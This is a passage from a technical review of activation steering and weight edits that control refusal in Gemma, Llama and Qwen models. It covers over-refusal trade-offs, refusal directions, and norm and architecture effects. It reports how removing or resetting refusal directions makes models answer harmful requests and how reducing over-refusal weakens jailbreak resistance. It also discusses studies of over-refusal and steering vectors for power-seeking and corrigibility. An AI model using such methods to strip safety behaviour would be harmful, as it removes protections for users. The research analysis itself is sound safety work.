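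An update can also be trained to preserve coherence. Xu and colleagues' method, SPLIT, trains the model to prefer the desired answer in each pair while keeping both answers likely. They scored the results from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, instruction-following and fluency. For direct weight changes, SPLIT scored about the same as RePS, an existing training method (1.62 against 1.64 in Gemma, 1.43 against 1.42 in Qwen). With LoRA in Qwen, SPLIT scored clearly higher, at 1.64 against 1.40.

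Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest steering strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a fixed limit on quality loss. The same procedure would work for a weight edit before release, with a coherence judge assessing long answers to both harmful and harmless prompts.

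## Over-refusal and other side effects on safety

An edit that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may have improved its ability to tell them from harmless ones, or may only have made it more likely to refuse in general. Everyday requests are a weak test of this because few of them look harmful. For example, most models complied with benign requests nearly as often after ROSI as before, but CBSE made five of six models refuse more of the OR-Bench requests that look harmful but aren't.

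### Better judgement or a lower threshold

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful prompt was at 11.8 along the refusal direction and the average harmless one at 6.8. Suppose the model refuses every prompt above the midpoint, 9.3, and steering adds 1 to each prompt's position.

| Request | Position before | Response before | Position after | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
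| Plainly harmful | 11.8 | Refusal | 12.8 | Refusal |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 8.9 | Answer | 9.9 | Refusal |
| Harmful, disguised by a jailbreak | 8.7 | Answer | 9.7 | Refusal |
| Everyday harmless | 6.8 | Answer | 7.8 | Answer |

Steering stops the jailbreak but also makes the model wrongly refuse the lookalike. Adding 1 to every position has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 9.3 to 8.3. Because the lookalike sits higher than the jailbreak, no uniform shift can stop the jailbreak without also refusing the lookalike. Multiplying every position by the same positive number wouldn't help either, since it keeps them in the same order. An intervention needs information beyond the position along this direction to separate the two requests.

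Later layers of a real model are nonlinear, so they may not behave like a single threshold. The example still suggests comparing over-refusal between interventions that make a model refuse the same share of harmful prompts. If an intervention improves the model's judgement, the model should wrongly refuse fewer harmless prompts in that comparison.

### Eleven directions at four strengths

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction comes from a different set of prompts. Seven sets concern safety and content, such as hate speech, crime or unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that a model should decline for reasons unrelated to harm, because they are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat it as a human.

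In Gemma, the cosine similarity between these directions ranges from −0.06 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had an average similarity above 0.95.

The researchers then added each direction to Gemma at four strengths and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones.

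| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Treating the model as human | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| XSTest | 96% / 24% | 95% / 65% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
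| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

At strength 100, the model refused almost everything, with over-refusal of at least 88% for all 11 directions. The paper concludes that the directions act like a single control, with nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal.

That description fits the extreme strengths better than strength 30, where over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Some of that range may arise because some directions have a larger effect per unit of strength, but the choice of direction also seems to matter at moderate strengths. The XSTest direction and the one for treating the model as human both produced 95% refusal of harmful prompts, but over-refusal was 65% with the first and 38% with the second.

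Most of the increase in over-refusal comes after refusal of harmful prompts has nearly reached its maximum. Increasing the steering strength along the crime direction from 10 to 30 raised refusal of harmful prompts by 3 points and over-refusal by 44 points.

It is less clear whether mild steering improved the model's judgement. The unsteered model got half of the test prompts wrong by design, so its rates of refusing harmful prompts and of over-refusal should both start at 50%. If they did, a strength of 10 raised refusal of harmful prompts to about 95% and cut over-refusal to between 20% and 29%. There is no obvious reason why adding refusal would make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts. In the matching results for Llama, the unsteered model starts at 44% and 26% instead of 50%, so the test conditions probably differ from the paper's description. From those rates, a strength of 1 raised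 Llama's refusal of harmful prompts by 2 to 16 points and its over-refusal by 4 to 8 points. At a strength of 2.5, over-refusal was between 70% and 100%.

The directions differ most clearly in the kind of refusal they produce. When steered with the direction for unsupported requests, Gemma cited its own limits in every refusal in a sample of 25 harmful prompts. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear, and several safety directions produced only refusals that cited harm. A detector that looks for stock phrases can miss some of these refusals. On the XSTest answers where human annotators agreed, phrase matching matched the human label 90% of the time, compared with 96% for WildGuard.

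The paper attributes the similar trade-offs to a shared core of features. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In each of three Gemma layers, about 880 to 890 of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal were the same for all 11 sets of prompts. But when the researchers steered with these features, they used only the top ten, so the overlap doesn't establish that the most influential features are shared.

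### One direction or many

Adding any one of the directions can make a model refuse, but removing it usually doesn't stop the model from refusing harmful prompts. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers. In Qwen, the figure ranged from about 1% to more than 70%.

The paper also reports that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, and treats this as evidence of a shared core. But an appendix lists the same figures for directions built in other ways. The mixed directions averaged only 35%, 38% and 46%, respectively, which is much weaker evidence of a shared core.

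Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control improves as they use more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. Control is good if adding the directions causes the behaviour, removing them suppresses it, and the answers stay coherent in both cases. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

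For refusal that comes from safety training, one direction was enough in both models, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. But more than one direction can work. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways, and all three worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama. The method that failed in Llama was principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before it looks for directions. That difference is the usual refusal direction, so the failure is not very surprising.

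The two papers are therefore compatible. Many directions can each trigger safety refusal, and a well-chosen one can control it in both ways.

Refusal in other contexts was much harder to control. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, removing five directions had little effect on Llama's refusals and made Qwen's answers incoherent. They conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. However, a model told to refuse may be using its general ability to follow instructions, which five directions are unlikely to capture. The directions also came from the ends of finished answers, where the model had already refused or complied.

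Neither result shows that steering improves judgement. To test whether a direction could cause refusal, Wang and colleagues counted each coherent refusal of 50 harmless requests as a success, so a perfect score meant an over-refusal rate of 100%.

### Less over-refusal, less resistance to jailbreaks

Steering can also make a model less likely to refuse. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) used it to reduce mistaken refusals in four models, then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

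They compared five methods: difference in means, a linear probe, a supervised vector, ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation. The supervised vector is trained to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines such training with a probe. Partial orthogonalisation starts with a direction for mistaken refusal, subtracts part of what it shares with the direction for genuine refusal, and removes the result from the activations. The training data for the other four methods included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vector would preserve those refusals.

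The table gives the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests, then to the same kind of requests with jailbreaks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97% / 55% | 88% / 60% | 95% / 92% | 92% / 60% |
| Difference in means | 93% / 27% | 86% / 44% | 87% / 77% | 96% / 44% |
| Linear probe | 87% / 25% | 85% / 46% | 87% / 84% | 96% / 48% |
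| Supervised vector | 98% / 36% | 93% / 55% | 92% / 83% | 96% / 44% |
| ReFT-r1 | 94% / 32% | 85% / 42% | 88% / 81% | 96% / 45% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 94% / 30% | 93% / 48% | 96% / 83% | 96% / 50% |

Safety on plain requests changed by −10 to +5 points. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations. The 35% to 55% drop that Goyal and Daumé report for Llama 3.1 8B is relative to the unsteered rate. Safety on plain requests held up partly because Goyal and Daumé chose each steering strength to reduce mistaken refusals while keeping genuine ones, but this procedure included no protection against jailbreaks.

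Steering often reduced over-refusal substantially, as intended. Difference in means raised compliance with the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench by 15 to 34 points, and partial orthogonalisation raised it from 43% to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in the same model, the supervised vector lowered compliance from 43% to 22% while safety under jailbreaks fell from 55% to 36%, so a model can evidently lose robustness without becoming more useful on harmless prompts.

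Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. If the threshold in the earlier example is 8.5, the model refuses both the harmless lookalike at 8.9 and the jailbreak at 8.7. Subtracting 0.5 from every position corrects the mistaken refusal but also lets the jailbreak through. The plain harmful request moves from 11.8 to 11.3 and is still refused, so an ordinary safety test would show no change.

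Steering has side effects beyond refusal. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on a supplied text, the models' accuracy stayed about the same with no text but fell by 10 to 25 points with a misleading one.

### Which other behaviours change

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of side effects in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested the steered models on 17 datasets covering seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement.

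Their measure of side effects is entanglement, the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the area they were steering:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

If four scores change by −12, +3, 0 and −4 points, $E$ is 6.5. Squaring removes the signs, so an improvement raises $E$ as much as an equally large loss. A high value therefore means that steering was imprecise, but not necessarily harmful.

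For refusal, Siu and colleagues steered only towards answering harmful requests. This changed results in every area except the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Explicit bias and moral judgement got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. Removing the refusal direction also brought one improvement, making Llama and Qwen less likely to alter a user's opinion while rewriting it.

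Across all targets, social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%, so reasoning benchmarks are a poor way to find this kind of damage.

The table gives the effect on harmful compliance divided by entanglement, so higher means a larger effect for the same amount of side effects.

| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
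|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Sets the component along the direction to a typical harmless value | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| DIM | Removes the direction | – | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| CAA | Adds a vector | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| PCA | Adds a vector | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| LAT | Adds vectors at several layers | −0.73 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

Removing or resetting the direction worked far better than adding a vector. Because entanglement cannot be negative, a negative ratio means that the model became less willing to answer harmful requests, the opposite of what Siu and colleagues intended. They instead interpret it as more entanglement than improvement. The results provide little evidence about the side effects of strengthening refusal, which need not be the opposite of the side effects of weakening it.

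### Limiting side effects by choosing when and what to steer

To limit entanglement, Siu and colleagues' standard procedure rejects any direction that changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless Alpaca prompts too much. They also tested steering without this check. It was at least as effective for harmfulness and hallucination, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. The check rejected every DIM candidate for refusal in Gemma, which is why the table has a gap there.

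The other way is conditional steering, which here steers the model only when the similarity between a prompt's activations and a stored vector passes a threshold. For harmfulness, this was as effective as steering without the check in all three models, with entanglement close to the standard level. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the Alpaca prompts used to set the threshold. When the team used conditional steering to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama, the model became partially jailbroken and far more biased.

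Conditional steering can use a second signal to decide when to steer. In principle, this lets it increase refusal of harmful prompts without increasing refusal of harmless lookalikes, which a uniform shift cannot do, but only if the signal separates the two. A permanent edit cannot be conditional in this way.

Another option is to remove one kind of refusal and leave the others in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this in Gemma by removing a direction for safety refusals. The test used 47 prompts for each kind of refusal, all of which the unsteered model had declined. With the direction removed, the model refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts that were incomplete, had no determinable answer, required abilities it lacked or treated it as human. The method therefore only partly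 separates safety refusals from the others, more than half of which also disappeared.

The same paper describes over-refusal as falling towards zero after the removal. But Gemma had answered all the harmless prompts in this test before the removal, so there were no mistaken refusals to reduce.

A weight edit can remove a direction exactly, so selective removal can be permanent, as can partial orthogonalisation, which also ends by removing a direction. Neither method fully solves over-refusal. Partial orthogonalisation explicitly accounts for genuine refusal, but it still lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models Goyal and Daumé tested.

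### Separating the safety cost from a steering vector

A vector for an unrelated trait can also weaken refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove only the part of the vector that does this. They tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

If $v$ is the steering vector and $\hat r$ a direction of length 1, the cleaned vector is

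$$v^* = v - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top v)$$

Li and Kasneci learn $\hat r$ by optimisation instead of using the known refusal direction, which would be an obvious choice. They optimise for directions whose removal restores, or even raises, the probability of typical refusal words on harmful prompts. One constraint keeps the effect on the intended trait close to the original, and another limits any increase in refusal words on harmless prompts. The optimiser puts more weight on a constraint while the vector violates it.

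They tested each model in seven attack scenarios, three of which involved attacks that were not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
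| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction helped only a little in two of the models, while removing the learned direction brought average attack success below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. Removing the learned direction also helped against the three new attacks. Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

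The cleaned vectors also kept most or all of the intended effect, averaging 105% in Qwen2.5 7B, 88% in Qwen2.5 14B and 113% in Llama. Li and Kasneci suggest that the useful and harmful parts of a vector may partly compete, which would explain values above 100%. Rescaling is a simpler possible explanation. Their general formula stretches the cleaned vector back to its original length, which enlarges whatever remains. If $v = (4, 3)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, removing the $\hat r$ component leaves (4, 0) and rescaling gives (5, 0), so the first component grows by a quarter.

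An experiment on Llama's corrigibility vector shows what the constraints do. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Version | Attack success | Over-refusal | Trait score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 points | −1.8 points | +1.68 |
| Both constraints | +1.6 points | −1.8 points | +1.75 |
| No limit on over-refusal | +0.2 points | +13.2 points | +1.50 |
| No limit on changes to the trait | −0.7 points | +9.8 points | −1.34 |
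| Neither limit | −0.7 points | +50.4 points | −4.15 |

(Another table in the paper gives −5.6 for the original vector's over-refusal.) Removing the limit on over-refusal lowered attack success by only 1.4 points but raised over-refusal by 15. With no limits, the optimiser lowered attack success by making the model refuse far more harmless prompts. Optimising only for safety can therefore produce a model that simply refuses more often.

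Removing more than one direction brought no clear benefit. With the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but cut the effect on the trait by more than half. Removing four or eight directions was no better than removing one at stopping attacks.

Li and Kasneci tested only vectors added while the model was running, but the cleaned vector is fixed, so a permanent edit can store it exactly in a layer with a bias and approximately elsewhere. The method could also be useful for edits that strengthen refusal. A developer could optimise the update itself under a limit on over-refusal, with lookalike prompts among the harmless examples.

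## Architecture and activation scale as causes of family differences

The same steering method can work well in one model family and badly in another. In many comparisons, the models did not receive the same intervention, so the difference may have a simpler cause than architecture. Even at the same steering strength, the intervention differs between models because the typical length, or norm, of the residual stream varies with depth, model size and family.

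### Relative strength

Relative strength corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector by the norm of the activation $h$ that receives it:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) steered the moral judgements of three chat models and chose the steering strengths to give similar values of $\rho$. Llama's norm in the table follows from the other two figures.

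| Model | Typical norm | Strength | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit weights | about 430 | 60 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16-bit weights | about 50 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | about 14 | 2 | 0.14 |

A strength of 60 in this Llama model would add a vector four times as long as the activation. A strength of 2 in the 4-bit Qwen model would change the activation by half a per cent. Anyone who used the same strength in both would wrongly conclude that the Llama family breaks easily or that the Qwen family resists steering.

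The steering had similar effects in both models, and Shi takes this as evidence that relative strength is what matters. The result fits that view, but a proper test would also compare the effects of unequal relative strengths.

The first two rows are more surprising because quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, is supposed to approximate the original weights, so it should not make activations eight times as long. Shi attributes the difference to quantisation, but no other evidence here supports that. Quantisation also cannot explain the gap between Qwen and Llama, since both ran in 4-bit form. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found similar steering effects in 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* But they scaled the steering vector to the activation norm, so their result does not show whether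 the norm changed. The safest course is to measure the norm in the exact version of the model that will run.

Norms also vary between sizes of one family. Wu and colleagues steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured the length of the unscaled steering vector as a fraction of the norm. Across five Qwen3 models, this fraction ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to size. Larger models seemed easier to steer, but any one of three corrections removed this trend: scaling the vectors, correcting the measure of success, or no longer using one fixed layer and strength.

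Using relative strength is not enough to make a comparison fair, because the best layer and strength differ between models. The table shows how many concepts passed the test for successful steering. The first row covers fewer concepts and uses a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a relative strength of 1.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer and strength for all | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
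| Layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The second row shows no decline with model size, although the first row alone might suggest that steering stops working in larger models. Wu and colleagues found no significant trend with size, but their margin of error does not rule out a moderate increase.

Their procedure would also suit refusal. A researcher scales the direction to length 1, measures the norm at each candidate layer, and tries several relative strengths on one set of prompts. The researcher then scores the best combination of layer and strength on a separate set, using random directions at the same relative strength as a control.

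Some weight edits scale automatically with the activation norm. ROSI and CBSE both add a shift proportional to the size of the output of the matrix or component they edit, whereas a fixed vector stored in a bias stays the same size regardless of the norm. Even with ROSI, the same $\alpha$ can produce different relative strengths in the residual stream, because layers differ in how much they add to it.

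### How much norms vary within a model

A single average norm can hide large differences between prompts and between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this spread in seven models on ten text collections, at three-quarters of each model's depth. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean for five of the models.

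| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, Gemma's activation norms vary more than six times as much as those of the Llama chat model of similar size. Suppose a fixed vector has a relative strength of 0.14 at the average norm. In the Llama model, its relative strength would be 0.15 for a prompt with a norm one standard deviation below average and 0.13 for a prompt one standard deviation above. In Gemma, the figures would be 0.30 and 0.09, so the same vector could be about three times as strong for one prompt as for another.

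The spread in Gemma also depends on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that many refusal studies use as harmless prompts, the spread is 62%, compared with 8% in the Llama chat model.

The order is reversed in the middle column, where Gemma is the least variable of the five. In Llama and Qwen, the first token often has an enormous norm because many attention heads attend to it by default. This makes the average norm over all prompt tokens a poor basis for calibration. If nine tokens have a norm of 10 and the first has a norm of 1,000, the average is 109. A vector with a relative strength of 0.14 by that average would have a norm of about 15, one and a half times that of each ordinary activation.

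Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of steering strengths in Gemma to reach the same average alignment with the steering direction. When they specified the intervention as an angle instead, the required setting depended much less on the norm.

Activation norms also grow with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) measured this growth in six models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and describes it as exponential. The pattern of growth differed even between models with the same basic architecture. A steering strength calibrated on one Qwen model may therefore be wrong for another, so norms need to be measured in each model.

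### Does preserving the norm prevent collapse?

*Selective Steering* argues that if changes in norm cause incoherence, a method that only rotates activations should be safer. Its method rotates activations towards or away from refusal, and only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. In eight models from three families, perplexity stayed below the paper's cutoff at every angle tested, while two earlier rotation methods often exceeded it.

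Repetitive loops can lower perplexity, so the paper's repetition scores are more informative. They give the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. The scores for the two rotation methods are averages over all angles.

| Model | Adding a vector | Rotation at all layers | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
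| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Selective Steering avoided most of the repetition in seven models but brought no benefit in Llama 3.1 8B. With the other two methods, both Gemma models produced almost nothing but loops. The comparison does not match relative steering strength between models, so this large apparent difference may not be due to model family.

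Implementation may matter as much as family here. The method in the middle column comes from Vu and Nguyen, who report that it gave coherent text at every angle in their models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B. It failed in their two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Llama and Qwen families. In the table, however, Gemma 2 9B scores 0.99 for repetition. One possible cause of this discrepancy is that Gemma 2 has extra normalisation steps, so code written for other families could rotate activations at the wrong point.

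*Selective Steering* attributes its advantage partly to preserving the norm, which it claims the older method fails to do. That claim is mathematically wrong. Let $p$ be the part of $h$ that lies in the plane of rotation. The older method replaces $p$ with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle, and the rest of $h$ is perpendicular to the plane, so

$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h - p \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

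At an angle of 0, for example, the older method turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (5, 0), which also has length 5. The paper's proof shows that the vector changes and then assumes that its length must change too.

The older method rotates every activation *to* a given angle, while the new one rotates it *by* a given angle. At 200°, the older method moves (3, 4) to (−4.7, −1.7) and the new one moves it to (−1.5, −4.8). The new method preserves differences in direction between prompts within the plane, which the older method erases, and this might help keep the text coherent.

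The paper's experiment on norm preservation compares two kinds of rotation at the angle that worked best for the new method, which puts the older one at a disadvantage. The experiment measures only harmful answers and refusals, so the evidence for better coherence comes from comparing complete methods that differ in both the layers and the kind of rotation.

Aparin and Gaintseva provide a better test of whether the activation norm itself matters. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at one layer, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text. In one comparison, they added a fixed vector and then either kept the activation's new norm or restored the original one. The results were nearly the same. This makes sense because the next layer normalises its input.

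A rotation that turned every token by the same angle also preserved the norm, but at high strengths it raised perplexity much more than this restored version did. Preserving the norm is therefore not enough to keep a model coherent, and how the steering is distributed across tokens also matters.

In a further experiment, they rotated every token's activation until it had a chosen cosine similarity $\gamma$ with the steering direction, then varied the activation's length. The second column below gives the relative strength, $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, at which adding a vector would produce the same cosine if the activation started perpendicular to the direction. The last two columns show perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

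| Target cosine | Equivalent relative strength | Perplexity, norm preserved | Perplexity, norm raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Angle matters far more than activation norm in the usable range. At a cosine of 0.3, where the average gain on the steering task is already six points, the norm makes almost no difference. Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise the last row, where a larger norm lowers perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity there is still 84 times its normal value, which makes the model unusable.

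The two papers disagree less than they seem to. *Selective Steering* has good evidence that its complete method reduces repetition when steering refusal, and Aparin and Gaintseva have good evidence that preserving the norm cannot be the whole reason. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test refusal, so their exact perplexity figures may not apply to it.

### Linear and affine steering

Some of the most direct evidence on refusal comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, a method for choosing a refusal direction from a model's activations rather than its answers. They compared linear steering, which adds the refusal direction $r$, with affine steering, which first resets the activation's component along $r$ to a typical harmless value:

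$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r^\top h) + \hat r(\hat r^\top \nu) + \alpha r$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1 and $\nu$ is the mean activation on harmless prompts. With $\alpha = 1$, affine steering moves every activation to the harmful mean along $r$. In the earlier example, the harmless mean was at 6.8 and the harmful mean at 11.8. Linear steering moves a token at 6.0 to 11.0 and one at −3.0 to 2.0, while affine steering moves both to 11.8. The two methods give the same result for an activation at the harmless mean along $r$, and their results differ more the further an activation is from that mean.

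The table shows how often each method made a model refuse harmless Alpaca prompts. These rates are for the standard version of the test, calculated from the paper's rates for a variant and the reported change between the two.

| Model | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 98% |
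| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 76% |

Gemma 2 27B responds only to affine steering, but Gemma 2 9B responds almost perfectly to both affine steering and a fixed vector. The two Gemma models differ more from each other than Gemma 2 9B does from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the difference is close to zero. Responding only to affine steering is therefore not a general Gemma trait, at least for inducing refusal. The Gemma 2 9B result also shows that a fixed vector can cause refusal even when activation norms vary widely.

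The largest Llama and Qwen models refuse less than their smaller relatives with either method. Siu and colleagues suggest that size may change how models represent refusal. Relative strength could also be responsible, because the tests used the unscaled direction in every model. If the harmful and harmless means have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the refusal direction has a relative length of

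$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

If a model's mean harmful and harmless activations have equal norms, the difference between them is about 0.14 times that norm at a cosine similarity of 0.99, and only 0.045 times at 0.999. Steering with this difference therefore has a much weaker push in a model where the two means are nearly parallel. Siu and colleagues found unusually high similarity between harmful and harmless activations in Gemma 2 27B, which could explain why linear steering failed there but not, by itself, why affine steering worked.

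The choice of direction is another possible reason. The method selects a direction separately for linear and affine steering, so the two columns may differ in direction as well as formula. In a variant of the test, the prompts used to choose the direction included an instruction to refuse everything. With the resulting change of direction, linear steering's rate of induced refusal in Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% to 46%. Affine steering used the same layers as before, and its rate stayed at 30%.

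Stronger steering did not reliably help either. Siu and colleagues used affine steering at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 to restore refusal in five models with little or no safety behaviour. A strength of 1 lowered attack success by 10% to 20%, with little effect on harmless prompts. At 2 and 3, results were inconsistent, and a Gemma 2 9B model with its refusal removed gave more harmful answers than before steering. They take this as evidence against a simple linear or affine representation of refusal. The steering may also have moved activations so far that later layers no longer processed them as harmful requests.

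### Which design features could be responsible?

Differences in width and depth cannot explain the gap in norms that Shi found, so something else about the models or the measurement must be responsible. If the typical size of each coordinate stays the same, the norm grows with the square root of the width. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and Qwen2.5 7B has a width of 3,584, so Llama's norm should be about 7% larger than Qwen's, but Qwen's was about 30 times as large as Llama's. Qwen also has fewer layers (28 compared with 32), and the measurements came from about the same relative depth (layers 10 and 11).

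Evidence on the effect of overall model size is mixed. Vu and Nguyen found incoherent text in their smallest models and suggest that these have too little capacity to keep features separate. But when Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.5, perplexity rose 19-fold in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with an average of 8-fold across all seven models. The angle was the same for every model, so relative strength does not explain the larger increase. Neither experiment isolates the effect of width, depth or parameter count, because the models also differ in training.

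The placement of normalisation layers is the most specific architectural candidate for explaining the family differences. Llama and Qwen2.5 normalise the residual stream before attention and before the MLP. Gemma 2 also normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the stream. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this causes Gemma's large variation in norms. They call this a hypothesis in the main text but treat it as established in the appendix, and they did not test it. It isn't obvious why the extra normalisation would have that effect, since it makes the size of each layer's output more uniform. Training two models that differ only in where they normalise would test the hypothesis directly.

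The extra step does have a clear consequence for weight edits. If $y$ is the output of the MLP, Gemma 2 adds

$$g \odot \frac{y}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)}$$

to the stream, where RMS is the root mean square of the coordinates and $g$ is a learned vector that rescales each coordinate. Suppose an edit to the down-projection changes $y$ from (3, 4) to (3, 9) to strengthen refusal, which lies along the second coordinate. A Llama layer would add (3, 9) to the stream. If a Gemma-style layer rescales its output to length 5, and we ignore $g$, it would add only (1.6, 4.7). The refusal component rises from 4 to 4.7 instead of 9, and the other component falls by almost half. Doubling the whole output would change nothing.

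The effect of editing an output matrix therefore has an upper limit in Gemma 2 but not in Llama. Steering added directly to the residual stream avoids this limit. The vector $g$ also distorts the direction, so an editor would have to divide the refusal direction by $g$ before writing it into the matrix. This follows from the equation, but its practical importance is unknown, since even the Gemma model in ROSI's main test is from the first generation.

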